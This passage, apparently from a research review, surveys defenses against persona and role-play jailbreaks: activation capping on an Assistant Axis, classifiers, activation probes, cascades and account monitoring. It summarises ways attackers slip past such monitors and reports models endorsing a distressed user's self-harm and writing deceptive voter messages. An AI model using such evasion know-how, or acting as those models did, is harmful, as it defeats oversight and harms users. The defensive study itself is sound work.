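There are many possible villains, and a defense that needs a separate detector for each of them will always miss some. Lu and colleagues instead looked for a direction that represents the Assistant. For each of their 275 roles they wrote five instructions and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They chose questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Another model judged whether each reply fully adopted the role. The researchers averaged the activations over each role's replies and did the same for replies in which the model was simply itself. At every layer of the network, the Assistant Axis is

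*v = average for the default Assistant − average over the fully adopted roles*

This direction is similar to the one along which the roles differed most. Lu and colleagues still recommend the subtraction, because in another model the roles might differ most in some other way.

Projecting the activations h onto the axis reduces thousands of numbers to one:

*p = ⟨h, v⟩*

The brackets mean multiplying the matching entries of h and v and adding up the results. A high p means the model's activations resemble those of the default Assistant, and a low p means they resemble those of a model playing another character. The number doesn't measure whether that character is good or bad.

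The projection depends heavily on what the user has just written. In simulated conversations, the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in p on the next reply, but hardly any of the change in p from the previous reply. Requests for code or practical instructions kept p high, while emotional confessions and questions about the model's inner life lowered it.

This drift can do harm even when nobody is attacking the model. In one simulated conversation, a distressed user grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B. When the user eventually spoke of wanting to leave the world behind, the model endorsed the idea. In such cases the user brings out the harmful behavior without trying to.

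### How activation capping works

Activation capping sets a minimum value τ for the projection. With v scaled to length one, the rule for each chosen layer is

*h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)*

If the projection is already above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the projection is 4 and τ is 10, the minimum is −6, so the rule adds six units of v, which raises the projection to 10. Everything at right angles to the axis stays the same.

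This cap sets a lower limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which reuses the method to stop models from gaming their tasks, calls it a floor and uses "cap" for an upper limit. Both kinds of limit differ from ordinary steering, which adds the same amount to every token whether or not the activations have strayed.

That difference could matter a great deal for many-shot prompts. Bigelow and colleagues found that a fixed push acts like a change in the prior, so a longer prompt can overcome it. A floor cancels any movement away from the Assistant along the axis, however large, so adding examples cannot increase their effect in that direction. In the theory, the cost of a many-shot prompt would be unbounded if the total effect of its examples were limited.

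However, the floor limits activations along only one direction, the axis. Lu and colleagues found that the main directions separating their roles accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations on ordinary chats. Examples could still influence the model through all the other directions. Testing capping on many-shot prompts of increasing length would show how much this matters.

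### What capping achieved

Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They got the best results from capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the second half of the network. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-play data, which they say is roughly the Assistant's typical value. If so, capping would also slightly alter many ordinary replies whose projections fall just below τ.

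On the 1,100 role-play jailbreaks, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent. The models did as well as before on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings raised the scores slightly.

These jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time without capping, so about 26 to 35 percent would still work after a 60 percent cut. An attacker who used to need one or two attempts would need three or four on average. For some requests, the number of attempts may have risen much more than this. But the 60 percent figure may slightly overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the best setting using the same tests.

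The ability tests did not include fiction, where capping seems most likely to do damage. Requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant. Capping would therefore take effect when a novelist asked for a convincing villain, and nobody knows how much it would weaken the writing.

In one conversation without capping, the first message told Qwen to be an information broker who arranges insider trading. The projection dropped, and the model then answered unethical requests. Questions about the broker's background lowered the projection further, while requests for ordinary explanations raised it. After enough explanations, the projection returned to the Assistant's range, and the model refused about half the time to help obtain a fake passport. When the researchers replayed the conversation with capping, the projection never dropped. Qwen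 still agreed to be the broker, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives.

Capping mostly stopped the role from changing what the model would do, though the user could still bring the role out. For most purposes this is better than blocking the role, because a safe model can still play characters. But the 60 percent figure covers only harmful answers, not how easily a user can get the model to speak as a criminal.

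The jailbreaks came from an existing collection, and their writers could not have planned for capping. No one appears to have published a test against an adaptive attacker, so the 60 percent figure applies only to attackers who do not change their approach. Capping might fail against a harmful character who closely resembles the Assistant, such as a calm and methodical financial adviser who recommends a fraud, because the projection for such a character might never fall below the floor. Encouragingly, Lu and colleagues found that activations near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, but they were not searching for exceptions.

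Capping also requires access to the model's internals on every reply. A company can arrange that for a model it hosts, though Lu and colleagues say that making capping practical in a product is still an open problem. People who download a model can run it without capping.

### Weaker protection in other languages

Lu and colleagues computed the axis from English text. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B and measured the cosine between each language's axis and the English one. Spanish was closest at 0.911 and Swahili farthest at 0.378. Noise explains little of this gap, because two independent runs agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili.

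In languages with less text on the web, the axes generally matched English less well, and the model's default replies started out farther from the English Assistant. Yoo and colleagues suggest that a smaller push might therefore be enough to bring out another character in those languages, which would fit earlier findings that jailbreaks succeed more often there.

This creates a problem for capping. Default replies in English stay above the English threshold, but the average default reply in each of the other 30 languages falls below it. Capping at that threshold would therefore alter the model's normal behavior in all 30 languages, and most in those with the least text. It is unclear whether this would make the model safer or only worse at languages such as Swahili. A developer could set a separate threshold for each language, but would need good role-play data in all of them.

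The choice of axis mattered much less against actual jailbreaks than the differences between the axes suggest. Yoo and colleagues tested a well-known persona jailbreak in nine languages while steering the model toward the Assistant. Strong steering cut the rate of clearly harmful answers from 51 to 23 percent, and the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. At one weaker setting, the language's own axis did better by 1.8 percentage points. So the direction found in English is still useful in other languages, even if the English threshold isn't. The reduction is also close to what capping achieved in English, and an attacker would need a little over twice as many attempts to get a harmful answer.

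### How role-play weakens refusal

A model might answer a harmful request in a role-play because it no longer recognizes the harm, or because it recognizes the harm and answers anyway. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tried to distinguish these explanations in four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Placing a request inside an ordinary-language role-play, with no access to the model's internals, cut refusal rates from between 41 and 99 percent to between 0 and 10 percent. (For three of the models the comparison also removed a standard system message, so the role-play may not account for the whole drop.)

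One of the four was Llama 3.1 8B, the same model on which the prompts of Su and colleagues had almost never worked. Their near-zero result therefore reflects those particular prompts and a strict definition of success more than the original model's resistance to role-play.

Chowdhury and colleagues paired every harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. Let r be the difference between the average activations for the harmful and harmless requests without role-play, and δ the same difference with it. They measured how much of the difference survives as

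*score = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²*

A score near 1 means the role-play barely weakened the difference, and a score near 0 means the difference almost disappeared. They calculated the score both at the words of the request and at the tokens just before the model's reply.

When role-play overcame a refusal, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the reply. When the model still refused, the score at the start of the reply was 0.26 to 0.30. The models apparently still represented the request as harmful, but this information had little influence on the answer. This fits what Husieva and Alvarez found in multi-turn attacks.

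The researchers then changed the activations to test for cause and effect. Restoring the missing difference just before the reply brought refusals back, in up to 100 percent of cases at the best settings. They ran this test on the same requests they had used to calculate the change, so the result looks better than it would on new ones. Edits of this kind also increased refusals on separate requests, but they made the models refuse too many harmless requests to be usable as a defense. One edit raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

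Another result raises doubts about any defense based only on the character. Adding a persona description to an otherwise complete role-play prompt raised harmful compliance by 12.4 percentage points on average, while other parts of the prompt had much larger effects. The persona's effect was smaller partly because compliance had less room to rise by the time it was added. Still, much of the effect of what people call persona jailbreaks may come from the situation and instructions that surround the persona. It isn't known whether those parts also move the model along the Assistant Axis. If they don't, capping would leave much of their effect in place.

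### Examples, prefill and recent models

Attackers don't have to describe a character, because examples can imply one. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, by Afonin and colleagues, reports that narrow examples in a prompt can make a model broadly misaligned. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, eight examples, which take almost no effort to supply, were enough to produce this effect in Gemini 3.1 Pro but not in GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, so the effort required depends greatly on the model.

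Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the testing report released with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, describes Mythos 5 as "somewhat more vulnerable" to prefill than other recent Claude models. This confirms a weakness that secondary reports had attributed to Fable 5. Most of the tests used Mythos 5, but Fable 5 has the same weights, with additional classifiers. A limited test of Fable 5 with its safeguards found it generally less vulnerable to misuse than Anthropic's recent public models.

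The prefill weakness affects character as well as content. Mythos 5 was more likely than other recent Claude models to continue a text in which it had supposedly begun to misbehave on its own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also found this. Anthropic does not consider the behavior entirely new or actively dangerous. A provider can block prefilling by not letting users write the start of the model's reply, but that doesn't help if an attacker can insert invented turns earlier in the conversation.

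Claude Sonnet 5 followed a similar pattern. Anthropic reports that it resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 and behaves better on most other measures, but is slightly more susceptible to prefill and to system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) that tell it to behave badly. This may reflect a trade-off. Anthropic had another Claude model review the Mythos 5 assessment against internal discussions. According to the review, the company had expected some of the regressions as a result of improving other things, but the review did not specify which ones.

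Overall alignment scores have not improved with every release. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on its automated audit, ahead of Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 then scored slightly worse than an Opus model on overall misaligned behavior. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Fable 5.1 is the same model with classifiers added, so both have the same underlying character. These audits measure how often a model misbehaves in situations the testers chose, not how many attempts or how much skill someone would need to make it misbehave.

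The Mythos 5 card also describes a case that resembles the findings of Chowdhury and colleagues. A tester asked the model for messages to voters that appeared to come from members of their own community. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that this could be deceptive, then produced the messages. The standing instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website reduced the problem, but businesses that build on the model write their own and may not include anything similar.

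## Classifiers that screen what goes in and comes out

Classifiers like those Anthropic adds to Claude Fable 5 can withhold a reply whichever character produced it, so they don't rely on the model staying in its assistant character. They have made some attacks take skilled people tens of hours on the topics they cover, but they add no protection on other topics.

### From written rules to training data

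*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's system, which starts from a list of rules in plain language called a constitution. The rules cover both permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and naming common medications. The permitted list is important because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples might learn to block chemistry in general.

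A helpful-only model, which is meant never to refuse, then writes requests for every category on both lists, followed by harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removes any refusals. In a step called augmentation, the researchers vary the examples without changing their meaning. They translate and paraphrase them, change the system prompt, and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining these changes. They also have a model invent new attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several turns. Finally, they add a large pool of ordinary harmless text. If a new danger appears, developers can edit the rules and generate new training data.

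### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

The first system used two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier read the prompt and labeled it harmful or harmless. It also learned to block prompts in which the user tries to set up a code with the model, since a reply in code might get past the output classifier.

The output classifier sees only the reply. It gives a new score after every token, so the system can show the reply as the model writes it and cut it off once a score passes a threshold. For training, each complete reply has a label y, which is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The classifier has to predict that label from every partial version of the reply:

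*loss = λ × next-token loss + sum over t of cross-entropy(y, pₜ)*

Here pₜ is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the whole reply is harmful. The cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. The next-token loss, weighted by λ, preserves the classifier's general ability to read text.

At the start of training, pₜ is the score at token t alone. Over the first three-quarters of training, it gradually changes into the highest score so far. The highest score matches how the system behaves in use. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, a reply that scores 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 on successive tokens stops at the second token, regardless of the third score. However, training on the highest score from the beginning can be unstable, because the classifier learns from only one token at a time.

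An output classifier has an advantage against many-shot prompts because it doesn't receive the examples as input. Even 256 of them can affect its score only by changing the reply.

### Three tests of the first system

Anthropic tested three setups, and their results are easy to mix up.

| | Prototype | Improved version | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
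| Attackers | 183 active participants, about 4,700 hours | 10,000 machine-made prompts | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours |
| Result | Nobody got all ten answers | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | Four participants got all eight answers |
| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more | Not reported |
| Added compute | High, no figure given | 23.7% | Not reported |

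Participants in the prototype test could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They were adaptive attackers, since they knew the system's architecture and, for most of the program, could revise an attack once after learning which answers had passed. None of the 113 reports that Sharma and colleagues received contained all ten answers at even half the detail of an unguarded model. Counting only answers with detail similar to an unguarded model's, the most successful participant obtained six across all their reports. Many of the better scores came from rewording the questions to sound harmless or from drawing out very long answers. The researchers believe many of these answers met the grading rules but were much less useful in practice than an unguarded model's. No successful attack used many-shot prompts, although these still worked on models without classifiers.

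This is strong evidence that the prototype was hard to break, but it also refused almost half of ordinary traffic, so no company could have used it. The improved version used smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted content. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. The 4.4 percent figure comes from prompts that were not revised in response to the classifiers, so it is weaker evidence than the prototype test of how well the classifiers resist determined people.

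Nobody cleared all eight levels of the public challenge in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. Role-play was among the most successful strategies. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, which roughly indicates what it cost to defeat an unchanging set of classifiers in early 2025, although many entrants would presumably not have done the same work for a criminal. Participants also had an automated grader to check whether the model's answers were good enough, which someone planning real harm would lack.

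### Judging the prompt and the reply together

The two classifiers worked separately, which was a weakness. A reply in code can look innocent without the prompt, and the prompt may look innocent until the model begins to answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that skilled testers could exploit this. The testers' attacks often made the model less capable. On a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 percent normally, 49 percent under one attack and 32.3 percent under another. The researchers worry about the gap between the two attacks because it suggests that others could find attacks that reduce capability even less.

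A single exchange classifier replaced the separate input and output classifiers. It scores each reply with the prompt as context, which the existing input classifier could do without special training. Because a larger model now had to read every reply, classification took 50% more compute.

Unlike an output classifier, an exchange classifier sees the prompt, so an attacker can write text meant to influence the classifier as well as the model. In the tests, though, the benefit of using the prompt to interpret the reply seems to have outweighed this disadvantage.

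### Probes on the model's activations

A cheaper detector can use work that the model has already done. A linear probe turns the model's activations at each token into a score by multiplying each activation by a learned weight and adding up the results:

*zₜ = w · hₜ + b*

Here hₜ contains the activations at token t from all the model's layers, w contains the weights, and b is a constant. A standard function converts zₜ into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 27 billion parameters, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

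Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. First, the researchers average zₜ over 16 successive tokens, so that one odd token cannot trigger an alarm. Second, they weight the loss at each token by

*weight at token t = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / (sum of exp(z̄/τ) over all tokens)*

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. This deals with a problem in the labels, which describe whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one later turns harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe to give that paragraph a 50 percent chance of harm. With τ at 1, a token scoring 3 has about 1,100 times the weight of a token scoring −4, so the probe can call the harmless opening harmless at almost no cost. A confident false alarm still receives a heavy penalty.

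On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the probe almost matched a classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either one alone.

### How a cheap first stage lowers the cost

A cascade uses a cheap detector on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. Its average cost per exchange is

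*average cost = cost of stage one + share escalated × cost of stage two*

Suppose a large classifier uses 3 units of compute per exchange and a smaller one uses 1. If the smaller classifier checks every exchange and escalates 10 percent to the large one, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, less than half of what the large classifier would use if it checked everything. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of that average, so the best way to save more is to reduce the compute it uses. Replacing it with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5 percent of exchanges lowers the average to about 0.17 units, roughly an eighth of 1.3.

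These are close to the proportions in Anthropic's systems. In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and sent about 10 percent of traffic on to the second stage. In the final version, a probe escalates about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the system judges those exchanges by a weighted average of the probe's score (0.55) and the classifier's (0.45).

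Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because its alarms don't block anything. Of 100,000 exchanges, the final system would send about 5,500 to the second stage and refuse about 50.

| System | Compute compared with the two separate classifiers | High-risk attacks found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
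| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

An attack is high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system adds about 1 percent to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

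The savings are well established, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because so few attacks succeeded. If the new system were no better than the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. The company's claim of an 87 percent drop in refusals is also generous. It compares the new rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38-point increase reported in 2025, which was not statistically significant. In the newer paper's figures, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 to 0.050 percent, and both systems in between refused less than the final one.

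Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak that met the half-detail standard. Attackers had found four such jailbreaks against the two separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the exchange classifier after 100 hours. Human testers needed about 15 minutes per success against the circuit breakers and adversarially trained models of 2024. That gap is very large, although the times aren't directly comparable because those testers wanted one answer at a time, not a reusable attack.

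None of this shows that the effort needed to jailbreak these systems is unbounded. Experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, where they report that it took substantial effort and automated tools. The red-teaming of the final system may not have included such attackers.

### Probes for hacking requests

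Google and Reflection AI have built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are harder to screen for than requests about weapons chemistry, because someone defending a network may ask much the same questions as someone attacking it.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on other kinds of text. Unlike Anthropic's probes, theirs read only the user's input, at one layer in the middle of the model. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99 percent of attacks placed in very long texts, because the surrounding text diluted their effect on the average. A harmful passage of 50 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only one part in 18,000. The researchers' preferred probe instead takes a weighted average over each stretch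 of ten tokens and keeps the highest result.

| Percentage of prompts | Simple probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Very long attacks missed | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives missed | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Harmless coding requests flagged | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
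| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |

A cascade of the preferred probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Google now uses probes based on this work in Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The preferred probe also missed more than two in five harmful requests that another model had turned into a natural part of a story, a result particularly relevant to characters.

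Reflection AI's probe also has to find where in a long session the harm occurs. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) divided sessions with an AI agent into passages and had a language model label each one, using several rounds of questions about the company's policy. Their probe has about 350,000 parameters and carries a summary of the session from one token to the next. With the threshold set to flag at most 5 percent of difficult harmless sessions, it caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages. The language model Kimi K3, used as a text classifier under the same limit, caught 72.7 percent. The probe raised a false alarm in 0.56 percent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Running it on an extra processor slowed the service by 0.6 percent.

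Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated attacker had developed against their model. Counting flagged attacks as blocked cut the success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. The attacker had never faced the probe, so these figures measure only how well the probe catches attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Even then, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of 88 harmful goals.

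### Detectors under adaptive attack

Anthropic argues that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. This may be true for an attacker who can only send prompts, but it is false for one with full access to the model and the detector.

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave attackers that access and tested four published detectors that use a model's internal signals. They set each detector to flag about 5 percent of harmless prompts. On Vicuna 7B, none of the four detected any of the adapted attacks. On Llama 2 7B, the detectors caught 0 to 28 percent.

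Some detectors also wrongly flagged many harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. The false positive rate of one of the four rose from 5 to 32 percent on such prompts. For another defense, which asks a language model to judge the prompt, it rose from 4 to 55 percent. Adding similar prompts to the training data usually reduced the false positives but often made the detectors miss more attacks.

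Zhang and colleagues propose a detector that follows a prompt through all the model's layers. At each layer, it ranks a stored set of harmless and malicious prompts by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, then records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. Harmless prompts usually stay near other harmless prompts throughout, while jailbreaks tend to move between the two groups. When attacks were adapted to evade the detector, it still caught 76 percent of them on Llama 2 and 85 percent on Vicuna. This is a large improvement, but the researchers designed these attacks themselves, and others may find better ones.

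*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes another detector, which monitors activations during the first few tokens of a reply. Its results were very uneven. On a Llama model, it caught all attacks of two adapted kinds, but only 65 percent of the variants chosen to keep the detector's score low. On a Mistral model, it caught none of the adapted attacks. In one of the Llama tests, it stopped every attack only because it stopped every reply, including the harmless ones.

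Even accidental changes can affect probes. *Latent Undertow* (2026) finds that ordinary typos sharply change the activations at the misspelled token, though the effect fades quickly over later tokens. This is a problem for probes that read a single position. Averaging over several tokens, as Anthropic does, should help.

Text classifiers can also fail when attackers try repeatedly. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, combined added safety instructions with a check in which the model reviewed its own reply in a fresh context. On Qwen2.5 7B, a fixed set of harmful prompts succeeded 9.7 percent of the time, while an automated attacker with ten attempts per request succeeded on 45 percent of requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding rates were 4 and 11.7 percent. If every request to Qwen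 had had the same 9.7 percent chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts would have succeeded on 64 percent, so some requests were evidently much harder than others.

Most of the increase on Qwen came from the extra attempts rather than from learning. In a smaller test, an attacker who never saw the replies did nearly as well as one who saw them. The defense also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points on a test designed to provoke such mistakes. These are small models checking themselves, so the results are weak evidence about Anthropic's purpose-trained classifiers.

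In an earlier version of this defense, a first-stage classifier decided which prompts needed protection. It passed 116 of 300 harmful prompts as safe, and those 116 produced 73 percent of all the successful attacks. A cascade can't stop an attack that its first stage fails to escalate, however good the second stage is. Cunningham and colleagues addressed this by setting the first stage of their earlier cascade to flag the vast majority of known attacks, but a new attack that the first stage misses still never reaches the second. The cryptographic results of Ball and colleagues point to a similar weakness in any prompt filter that uses much less compute than the model it protects.

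### The character behind the filter

All these systems look for dangerous content or requests for it. If a prompt has brought out a cruel character, a weapons classifier will stop that character from explaining how to make a nerve agent, but not from humiliating the user, lying about an investment or urging someone to leave their family. The classifier withholds some of what the character might say, but in the terms of the mixture model, it doesn't change the prior odds of the character or the evidence that each example adds.

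*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of that January's research, notes that the Anthropic and Google systems both focus on misuse and leave misalignment aside. This was a reasonable choice for weapons, where an attacker usually needs many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues describe a simplified project in which an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If there are ten independent steps, the chance of getting ten detailed answers is only 0.6 percent, so a classifier that often fails can still stop most projects.

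One message from a harmful character may be enough to push a vulnerable person toward a terrible decision or to make an agent send a fraudulent email. A filter that blocked 40 percent of such messages would reduce the harm, but it would lack the multiplying effect that makes weapons classifiers so useful when an attacker needs ten successes.

Characters also increase the number of unsafe answers that other safeguards have to catch. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models with an assigned persona answered more unsafe requests than the same models without one, in every category except discrimination. The difference shrank as conversations continued. The models with personas also refused more harmless requests at first, so a persona seems to make a model worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones.

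Some of the harm involves no attacker. In simulated conversations by Lu and colleagues, models that had drifted away from the Assistant reinforced a user's delusional beliefs and supported a user's social isolation. A filter for weapons or hacking would not flag those replies. *ContextEcho* (2026) finds that drift is also common in long coding sessions, though it varies greatly between models. Across 23 models, a judge's rating of how assistant-like the replies were changed by between −0.15 and +0.83 points on average, on a scale from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The benchmark measures a change in manner, which need not be dangerous, and it doesn't block anything.

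### Filters aimed at characters

Developers could write a classifier constitution that covers harmful characters. Sharma and colleagues say their method can be adapted to threats from a misaligned model, and nothing in the training procedure limits it to chemistry. The difficulty would be false positives on fiction. An exchange classifier might distinguish a threat in a thriller from a threat to the user, since it can check whether the user asked for a thriller. It would have more trouble if a user asked for a story and then gradually stopped treating it as one.

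The closest thing to a tested detector for harmful characters is the "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. A filter that used this feature and flagged 0.05 percent of ordinary instructions, the share of traffic that Anthropic's system refuses, would catch about 21 percent of persona jailbreaks. This estimate assumes that the feature's scores for persona jailbreaks and ordinary instructions follow bell curves of equal width.

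The feature might be more useful as the first stage of a cascade. If it were allowed to escalate 5.5 percent of ordinary instructions, the same share that Anthropic's probe escalates of its traffic, it would catch about 81 percent of the persona jailbreaks under the same assumption. A second stage would then have to separate exchanges involving a dangerous character from fiction, satire and training for bank staff. No one appears to have published results for such a system. The Assistant Axis could also serve as a first stage, though it would escalate benevolent characters as well as harmful ones.

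*Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a detector, already in use, that monitors working agents for changes in character. It compares incoming text with stored positive and negative examples and needs no access to the model's internals. Many of its alarms came from automatic notices, such as messages about a finished task, whose technical vocabulary resembled the negative examples. Skipping those notices cut false alerts by an estimated 80 percent in the developers' own sessions. The fix is sensible, but the detector now ignores any text that carries the markers of an automatic notice, so an attacker who could imitate those markers might go unnoticed.

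Reflection AI hopes to build probes that can detect a new kind of behavior from a user's description, without training a new probe for each policy. A company could then describe the character it wanted to exclude, such as an adviser who flatters clients into bad investments. The company would still need to test the probe on realistic examples of that character and on similar but harmless conversations, to see how many of each it flags.

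## Monitoring and repair after release

When a classifier flags an exchange, the provider learns that someone may be looking for a jailbreak. It can then ban the account, study the attack and retrain its safeguards. These measures can make attacks much harder when finding a jailbreak takes many attempts or the attacker needs it to keep working. They help less against someone who needs only one reply from a harmful character.

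### How bans add to the cost of a search

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and leads to a ban with probability q. On average the attacker makes 1/p attempts and loses q/p accounts along the way. If an attempt costs c and a new account costs a, then

*expected cost = c/p + a × q/p*

If an attack succeeds once in 20,000 attempts and each attempt costs five cents, the expected cost of a success is $1,000. If one attempt in a hundred also leads to a ban and a new account costs $20, the attacker loses 200 accounts, worth $4,000, which brings the total to $5,000. For an attack that works one time in three, the same monitoring raises the expected cost from 15 cents to 75 cents. The cost is five times higher in both cases, but 75 cents is still very little. Bans therefore work best alongside defenses that already make success rare.

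A provider can't make q very high, because innocent people also trigger classifiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports the company's figure that this happened in less than 5 percent of the model's sessions on average at launch. At 5 percent, a person with 100 sessions a month would have about five flagged, and a biologist might have many more. An attacker with enough accounts could keep the number of flagged sessions on each one in that range. The provider then has to connect the accounts, for instance by noticing that they all send variations on the same odd prompt.

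Banning an account also penalizes the attacker only if the attacker owns it. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business logins, so a ban would penalize the victim. A ban would likewise fall on the wrong person when the harmful text arrives in a document or a tool's output, as in one of the experiments by Liu and colleagues. The provider can still learn from the text, but the person who wrote it has no account to ban.

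### Keeping data long enough to connect the attempts

A developer can connect separate attempts only if it keeps a record of them. If it checked each exchange separately and then deleted it, it would miss an attacker who asked one innocent-looking question from each of forty accounts. SecurityBrief Asia reports that when Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, including traffic that comes through other companies' services. The company said it would use the data to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to reduce false alarms, but not to train new models.

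Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use a model whose provider kept their data, so Anthropic announced a system that will let customers store the records in their own cloud accounts. Its software will check for suspicious patterns over a rolling period and send any warnings to the customer's staff, without an Anthropic employee reading the exchanges. This is sensible when an outsider has obtained an employee's password, but it would work less well if the customer were the attacker, since the customer reviews the warnings. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with no data retention, so Anthropic presumably cannot compare their exchanges over time.

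The signs of misuse that Anthropic lists for this system include stolen logins and work on cyberattacks or biological weapons. Someone who tries hundreds of prompts to bring out a cruel or manipulative character may show none of these signs, in which case q is close to zero and monitoring adds almost nothing to the cost. A provider could search stored conversations for such characters, but no one appears to have published results from doing so. There also seem to be no public figures on how many accounts an attacker typically loses while looking for a prompt that works, so it is uncertain how much monitoring adds to the cost even for weapons and hacking.

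### Blocking a class of attack from one example

After a provider finds a successful attack, it can try to block similar ones before others use them. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works when the provider has seen only a few examples. They assumed the provider would miss some attacks as they happened but recognize them afterward.

The researchers had a language model read one successful jailbreak, summarize its strategy and write new jailbreaks in the same style for other harmful requests. They made 1,000 attempts for each strategy. They then fine-tuned an input classifier on the results and ordinary queries, and set its threshold so that it would refuse about as often as before.

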